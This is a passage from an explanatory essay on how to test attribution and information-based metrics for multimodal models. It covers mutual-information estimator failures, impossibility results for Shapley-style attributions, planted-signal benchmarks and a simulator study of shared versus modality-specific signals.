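PID is built on mutual information, whose estimators have the same transfer problem. In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) point out that developers typically test these estimators on normal distributions or single-number variables. The five-rule test, as the preprint describes it, uses both. *Beyond Normal* shows how to construct a wider range of distributions with known mutual information, and discusses how estimators handle many dimensions, sparse interactions, long tails and high mutual information.

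A simple case shows how a pass can fail to transfer. Let X and Y be standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Their mutual information is −½·ln(1 − 0.81) = 0.83 nats, and an estimator that assumes normal variables gets this right. Replacing X with X³ leaves the mutual information unchanged, because cubing is reversible, but lowers the correlation to 0.70. The same estimator then returns 0.33 nats, even with unlimited data.

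The Gaussian PID estimator failed in the same way on Zhao and colleagues' distorted data. Developers can run this check on any information-based metric, because distorting each input separately with a reversible function doesn't change the correct contributions. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) is among the latest work on such tests.

### Correct scores that don't answer the question

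A metric can be exactly right on the real model and still mislead the people who use it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves this for the large class of methods that are complete (the scores add up to the change in the output) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each). If the possible models include sufficiently complex functions, then for any score and any behaviour near a given case, some model has both.

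An input's Shapley value does not show how a small change in that input would affect the output. Two models with one input x, uniform between 0 and 1, illustrate this. For a single input, the Shapley value is the output minus the average output. Model A returns x − 0.5 when x is between 0.4 and 0.6, and −1.25 elsewhere. Its average output is −1, so its Shapley value at x = 0.5 is 0 − (−1) = 1. Model B returns 0.5 − x in the middle range and −1.25 elsewhere, and its Shapley value at x = 0.5 is also 1. But a small increase in x from 0.5 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. If model A returned +1.25 outside the middle range, its Shapley value at x = 0.5 would be −1, although its outputs near that point would be the same.

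This matters for recourse, where someone refused a loan wants to know which change would help. In the worst case, using the score alone to decide whether to raise or lower an input is no better than guessing. This problem doesn't appear with linear rules, because a positive score for an above-average input then always means that raising the input raises the output.

Shapley values can still be correct by their own definition under the theorem, and a gradient would answer the loan applicant's question for small changes. The theorem doesn't apply directly to Amit and colleagues' score, because a share of unique information is not a complete and linear attribution. It also shows only what can happen, and trained models may rarely behave like A and B. Still, nobody can rule out such behaviour from the scores alone.

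*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the result depends on complex functions and that it offers no way forward. The paper's theorems show that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, which it considers more surprising. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. That seems sensible for correlated words or pixels, and metrics that give one score to the whole text and one to the whole picture already do it crudely. But an interaction between text and picture involves both groups, and this grouping doesn't determine how to divide the interaction between them.

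### Tests between formulas and real models

Developers can make the test more realistic in stages while keeping an answer key. For example, they could plant a known signal in real data by adding a small square, randomly red or blue, to each photograph and training a model to answer according to the square's colour. They would then check that changing the colour in new photographs changes the answer and that changing the text doesn't. If both checks succeed, the picture's share should be 100 percent, and the answer key is based on the model's behaviour as well as on the rule.

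The second step is important because a network may use only part of the planted evidence. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, by Faber and colleagues, describes this problem in graph neural networks. Suppose the rule is that a person is at risk if at least one contact is infected, and someone has two infected contacts. An answer key based on the rule lists both, but a network could reach the right answer from either. A method that correctly reports the one contact the network used would lose points for omitting the other.

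Another option is to pass simulated data through trained models. Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, built a simulator to do this for cancer research, where the two modalities are tissue images and gene activity. Their framework, DECAT, classifies the signal behind a prediction as shared by both modalities, specific to one, spurious or absent. It can also return "indeterminate", which a pair of percentages adding up to 100 cannot express.

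The simulator draws hidden variables for shared biology, for biology specific to each modality, and for batch effects such as differences between laboratories. Each modality is a mixture of the relevant variables plus noise. The researchers trained models on these mixtures without labels, froze the models, and only then generated labels from chosen hidden variables. This let them reuse each of 2,555 trained representations for many questions with known answers.

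CLIP, a widely used method for matching images with text, and the older canonical correlation analysis (CCA) both produce a single embedding per modality. With either one, DECAT identified shared signals in 95 to 98 percent of cases and absent signals in at least 94 percent. Testing only those two situations would have missed a serious failure. When the signal was specific to the tissue images, DECAT never identified it and in most cases wrongly classified it as shared. More data made this worse. For CCA, false findings of a shared signal rose from almost none with 50 evaluation samples to 22 percent with 1,000.

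The simulator's mixtures are linear and its hidden variables Gaussian, so Steiner and colleagues also used real embeddings from 8,979 patients with constructed labels. They built labels with a shared signal from the directions in which the two modalities correlate most strongly, labels specific to the gene data from the directions left over in that data, and labels with no signal at random. With models such as CLIP, DECAT wrongly detected a shared signal in most cases where there was none. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 22 percent, because the mix of cases differs, but the error persisted with real embeddings.

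Amit and colleagues could run the same kind of test with the embeddings they already have. They would keep the real pairs of text and image embeddings, discard the model's output, and compute a new Y from the image embedding alone. The text would then have exactly zero unique information but, unlike in the five-rule test, plenty of redundant information. Y should not be the metric's own image cluster, because the estimate for the text would then be zero automatically, as it is under Y = X2.
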